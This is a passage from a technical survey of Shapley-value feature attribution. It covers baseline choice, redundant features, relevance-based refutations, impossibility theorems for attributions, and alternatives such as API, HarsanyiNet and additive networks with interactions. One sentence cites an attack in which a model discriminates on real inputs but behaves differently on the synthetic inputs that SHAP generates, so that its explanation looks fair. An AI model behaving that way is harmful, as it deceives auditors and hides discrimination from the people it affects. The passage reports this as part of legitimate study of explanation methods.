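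A zero baseline also gives zero attribution to any variable whose actual value is 0, whatever the function is, because masking that variable changes nothing. For XOR with the first variable at 1 and the second at 0, the function looks purely first-order, with a value of 1 for the first variable, even though changing the second variable to 1 would change the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if a medical model codes an absent symptom as 0, that absence always receives zero attribution.

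Replacing masked variables with random bits avoids this problem. It also distinguishes AND from OR when both variables are 1. Each variable then has a Shapley value of 3/8 for AND and 1/8 for OR. The values are smaller for OR because its output is usually 1 even when both inputs are random.

### Shapley values as measures of importance

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues, largely from small models with known formulas, that Shapley values are not a good general measure of a feature's importance. The same researchers proposed Shapley residuals a year later.

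One of these models multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and each averages zero, masking any of them by averaging makes the expected product zero. The only nonzero interaction is the one among all the features, so each feature receives an equal share of the output. With two features equal to 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

Whether equal shares are misleading depends on the question. They make sense for proportional changes, because doubling either feature doubles the output. They are misleading for changes of a fixed size, because adding 0.1 to the small feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the large one raises it by only 1 percent.

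Kumar and colleagues connect this limitation to the additivity axiom. Without that axiom, we could give nothing to features that have no effect and divide the score equally among the others. This rule would be useless for a linear model, because it would give the same share to features with huge and tiny coefficients. They consider Shapley values just as uninformative for the product.

In another example, the single feature x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², which averages 0. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, so the Shapley value of x is also 2. This person might conclude that raising x further would raise the score, but 2 is the maximum. With only one feature there are no interactions, and the explanation is exact whether or not x is masked. It misleads because the Shapley value measures the difference from the average output, while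 the person wants to know the effect of a small change in x.

### Copies of a feature

Redundant features cause a different problem. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which each have mean zero and equal 1 on the input. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. We then add a feature C that always equals B, and mask by conditional averaging, which infers missing features from the visible ones. By the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, A's Shapley value rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each.

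The outputs on real data do not change. In general, adding the copy changes A's value by a sixth of the interaction between A and B. If A and B did not interact, A would keep its value, and B and its copy would split B's original value. An auditor who includes both a protected characteristic and its perfect proxy can therefore reach a different conclusion from one who includes only the characteristic.

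Asymmetric Shapley values, one proposed remedy, average only over orders in which a cause arrives before its effects. If B causes C, then C receives zero, and Kumar and colleagues state that A and B return to their original values. But if all the permitted orders have equal weight, A still gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, because A arrives after B in two of the three orders. Merging B and C into one variable restores the original values of 1/2, but the auditor has to know that they are copies.

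Masking features without regard to their correlations gives no credit to a feature that duplicates another but that the model doesn't use. However, this masking creates unrealistic inputs, and Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits them. In the attack, a model discriminates on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so its explanation looks fair.

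Correlated features also make rankings unstable between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. Of two equally accurate models, one may rely more on the first of two correlated features and the other more on the second, so any fixed ranking of the two features is wrong for one of the models.

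Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people interpret the values correctly. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. They recommend starting from a specific use and choosing a method for it, rather than looking for one general measure of importance.

### Irrelevant features with high values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge Shapley values against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees the prediction if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

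One of their models reads three bits. It returns the second bit if the first is 1, and the third bit if the first is 0. For the input 1, 0, 1 it returns 0. The first two bits guarantee this result, so the third is irrelevant. If we mask by averaging over both values of a bit, the Shapley values of the three bits are −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8. The third bit receives credit because it raises the expected output when the first bit is unknown.

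In this example the irrelevant bit at least has the smallest value. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a two-feature model where the order is reversed:

| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1, and feature 1 alone guarantees it. The expected output is 0.75 if we know neither feature, 1 if we know feature 1, 1.25 if we know feature 2, and 1 if we know both. This gives interactions of 0.25 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and −0.5 for the pair. Feature 1's own effect and its half of the pair's interaction cancel, so its Shapley value is 0, while feature 2, which is irrelevant here, has a Shapley value of 0.25.

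*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. According to *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), an irrelevant feature can have the largest value when there are four or more variables. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model of limited steepness with the same fault, so the problem is not confined to binary features. These proofs do not show how often trained networks behave this way.

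They also do not show that the Shapley values are miscalculated. Learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the value of 0.25 correctly averages this increase of 0.5 with the zero effect that feature 2 has once feature 1 is known. It would be a mistake to read the value as the answer to a question about guarantees.

### Changing the value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value function, not the Shapley formula, and Il Idrissi and colleagues hold a similar view. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement that sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. With this value function, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature model, feature 1 has a value of 1 and feature 2 has a value of 0. In the three-bit model, the values are 1/2,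 1/2 and 0.

The new value function discards other information. When both inputs are 1, AND and XOR have the same score on every masked state, because only the two variables together guarantee the output. Each variable gets 1/2 in both cases, and the full list of interactions is also the same. OR also gives 1/2 to each variable, although either one is enough to guarantee the output. The new values show which features help to guarantee a prediction, but not whether they raise or lower the output or by how much.

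A guarantee is also hard to check for a complex model, since it must hold for every possible value of the other features. For such models, the tool nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, so a feature set it accepts might fail on an input outside the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. For decision trees, the average overlap was about 0.84 on one dataset and 0.70 on another. It was 0.05 for one set of boosted trees and zero for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two rankings is therefore too strong for the decision trees. The low figures confirm that the choice of value function matters in practice, but overlap doesn't measure which ranking is more useful.

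### No better than guessing

The third negative result concerns small changes to an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, here measured from the model's average output over a baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

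Suppose a feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and we want to explain two models at x = 0.5. The first model outputs x. The second outputs 1 + 3x when x is negative and 1 − x otherwise. Both models output 0.5 at this point and average zero, so any complete method gives the feature 0.5. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any model behavior near the input and any attribution value, some sufficiently flexible model has both. The proof adjusts the model far from the input, which changes its average output without affecting its behavior nearby.

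No test based on a feature's attribution can therefore reliably tell two local behaviors apart. A test's sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it correctly identifies each behavior. By the theorem, their worst-case values over all models in the class sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, with some of the baseline data lying outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of models includes functions made of a few linear pieces outside that range. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions do reveal the effect of changing a feature.

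Attributions could be much more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case over all possible networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering the feature would, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

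The test of direction is weaker evidence against attributions than it looks, because it used a rule that fails even for linear models. The rule was that raising a feature would help if its attribution was above some threshold. For a linear model, the Shapley value is the coefficient times the difference between the feature and its average, so a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative Shapley value whenever it is below average. Someone who also knows the feature's value and average can recover the coefficient, but the rule did not use them. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, perhaps because the difference between the feature and its baseline then always has the same sign. People often read attributions the way the rule does, so the result is still a useful warning.

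### Simpler models or direct queries

Restricting the class of models is one way around the theorem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down which model made a prediction. They start with all models in a class that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less able, as a group, to fit random labels than the starting set.

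By this standard, SHAP explanations are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but they are informative for shallow trees. For additive models, Shapley values recover each feature's contribution. So whether an attribution is informative depends on what the user already knows about the model. The standard is fairly lenient, because even a small reduction in complexity counts.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting how steep a model can be does not exempt SHAP from their theorem, because the model's behavior far from the input can still change the attribution. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could instead disclose that a model is simple, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

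We can also answer questions about changing a feature by changing it and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for models of limited steepness. To find out whether a 5 percent change in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can change the output by more than 1 percent, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to succeed over 90 percent of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so a question about a single feature needs far fewer.

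### Keeping only positive interactions

In the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues, the deciding feature got zero because a negative interaction canceled its own effect. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that Shapley values regularly undervalue important features in this way. They rewrite the Shapley value of a feature i as its effect alone plus its pairwise interactions in every context:

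φ(i) = v({i}) − v(∅) + Σ over all j ≠ i and all T without i and j of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · Δ({i,j}, T),

where Δ({i,j}, T) is the interaction of i and j when the features in T are also present. Their main example is a model with eight features that are each 0 or 1:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

Alone, x₈ contributes 7 and x₄ contributes 4, but when all eight features are present, x₈ has a Shapley value of only 2.5 and x₄ has 3.25. Three other features could almost replace x₈, and these overlaps count as negative interactions. Saturation has a similar effect, for example when probabilities are close to 1.

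Chang and colleagues propose Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), which uses the Shapley formula but replaces every negative Δ with zero. In the example, API assigns 4 to x₄ and 7 to x₈. If a model has no negative interactions, API equals the Shapley value.

It is debatable whether the original Shapley values were wrong. Removing x₄ from the full input lowers the output by 3, while removing x₈ lowers it by only 1, so the Shapley values rank the two features correctly for removal. API ranks them correctly by the effect each has on its own. Since all the interactions in this model are negative or zero, a feature's API value equals its effect on its own. The eight API values add up to 32, although the output is 11.

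Applying API to the two-variable functions shows what it changes:

| Function | Output | Shapley value of each | API of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |

API gives AND and OR different values and no longer hides the variables of XOR, but it gives OR and XOR the same values. In the model of Létoffé and colleagues, API gives the deciding feature 0.25 instead of 0, but it gives the irrelevant feature 0.5.

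Chang and colleagues deliberately give up efficiency. API also loses additivity, because it treats positive and negative interactions differently. If we reverse the sign of the AND function, its interaction becomes −1 and both variables get zero. In a two-class classifier, the log odds of one class are the negative of the log odds of the other, so API can highlight different words when explaining why a review is positive than when explaining why it is not negative.

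To test attributions for image classifiers, Chang and colleagues divided each picture into 400 patches and restored them to a blank image in order of importance. With API, they needed an average of 203 patches to closely reproduce the original class probabilities, compared with 282 for approximate Shapley values and 272 for KernelSHAP, the regression method of Lundberg and Lee. This is good evidence that API identifies a compact set of sufficient patches. However, starting from a blank image favors features that have large effects on their own, which API emphasizes.

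In a negative film review, API highlighted the phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", while the approximate Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be". The longer phrase is easier to understand, but nobody knows which words the model needed, so this example can't show which method is more accurate.

### A network built from interactions

We can also know the right answer by designing a network whose interactions are visible. *HarsanyiNet* is a network architecture that computes its output and the exact Shapley values in a single run. Each of its internal units stands for one set of input variables. Variables outside the set must not affect the unit, and masking any variable in the set must make the unit output zero.

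The network enforces this layer by layer. Each unit combines the outputs of several units in earlier layers, but a gate sets it to zero if any of those outputs is zero. Its set of variables is the union of the earlier units' sets. For example, a unit built from one for "never" and one for "fails" can be active only when both words are present.

The final output is a weighted sum of all the units, so each unit contributes its output times its weight to exactly one Harsanyi interaction. Splitting each contribution equally among the inputs in its interaction, then adding up each input's shares, gives the Shapley values. This takes almost no computation beyond running the network once.

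Three units are enough to compute XOR, one for each variable with a weight of 1 and one for the pair with a weight of −2. When both variables are 1, all three units output 1 and the total is 0. Each variable's Shapley value is 1 − 2/2 = 0. These Shapley values are exact but still don't show the interactions, though we can read those directly from the units as 1, 1 and −2.

HarsanyiNet is sparse by design, since it can't have more nonzero interactions than units, but it is not necessarily low-order. An earlier design, ShapNet, computed exact Shapley values only if interactions were limited to a few variables, usually four. HarsanyiNet has no such limit, so a first-order or second-order approximation of its output can still be poor. A developer also can't use it to explain an existing network and has to train a HarsanyiNet instead. Its Shapley values are exact only for its own way of masking.

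### Additive networks of a chosen order

Neural additive models instead limit the order of interactions. The basic form has a small neural network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so it has no interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies versions with additional networks for chosen groups of features. The order of the Harsanyi interactions then can't exceed the size of the largest group, as in any additive model with fixed replacement values.

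Refaeli and colleagues report much higher accuracy for models with interactions than for models without them. They trained two versions of a second-order model on nine tabular datasets, including census, credit and medical data. One version had a network for every pair of features, while the other allowed features to interact only within small separate groups. The two versions were equally accurate on four datasets and differed by at most 1.6 percentage points on the others, so most pairs were apparently unnecessary.

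They also raised the order of the grouped version on bicycle rental data. Its accuracy was 91.6 percent at order two, 91.8 at order three and 93.0 at order four. The second-order model with all pairs reached 92.3 percent, so allowing more pairs helped more than adding triples within small groups. The groups also grew from four to six features as the order rose, which may account for part of the improvement.

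Some questions about a model can be hard to answer even when its interactions are low-order. Refaeli and colleagues look for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, the same kind of guarantee that Huang and Marques-Silva use to define relevance. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the model's size if the model has no interactions, but interactions of even a small fixed order make the problem as hard in the worst case as it is for a general neural network.

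The difficulty comes from features that appear in more than one term. Suppose a model adds one term for features 1 and 2 to another for features 2 and 3, and predicts "yes" when their sum is at least 0. With features 1 and 3 fixed, the terms are −2 and 3 if feature 2 is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so features 1 and 3 guarantee the prediction. Taken separately, though, each term can be as low as −2, for a total of −4. A method that checks the terms one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that feature 2 must also be fixed to guarantee the prediction.

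If features interact only within small separate groups, an algorithm can check each group as a whole and efficiently find the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. On German credit data, Refaeli and colleagues found sets containing 31 percent of the features on average, compared with 55 and 66 percent for two methods that remove features one at a time. The guarantee covers only small changes to the remaining features, so a larger change could still alter the prediction.
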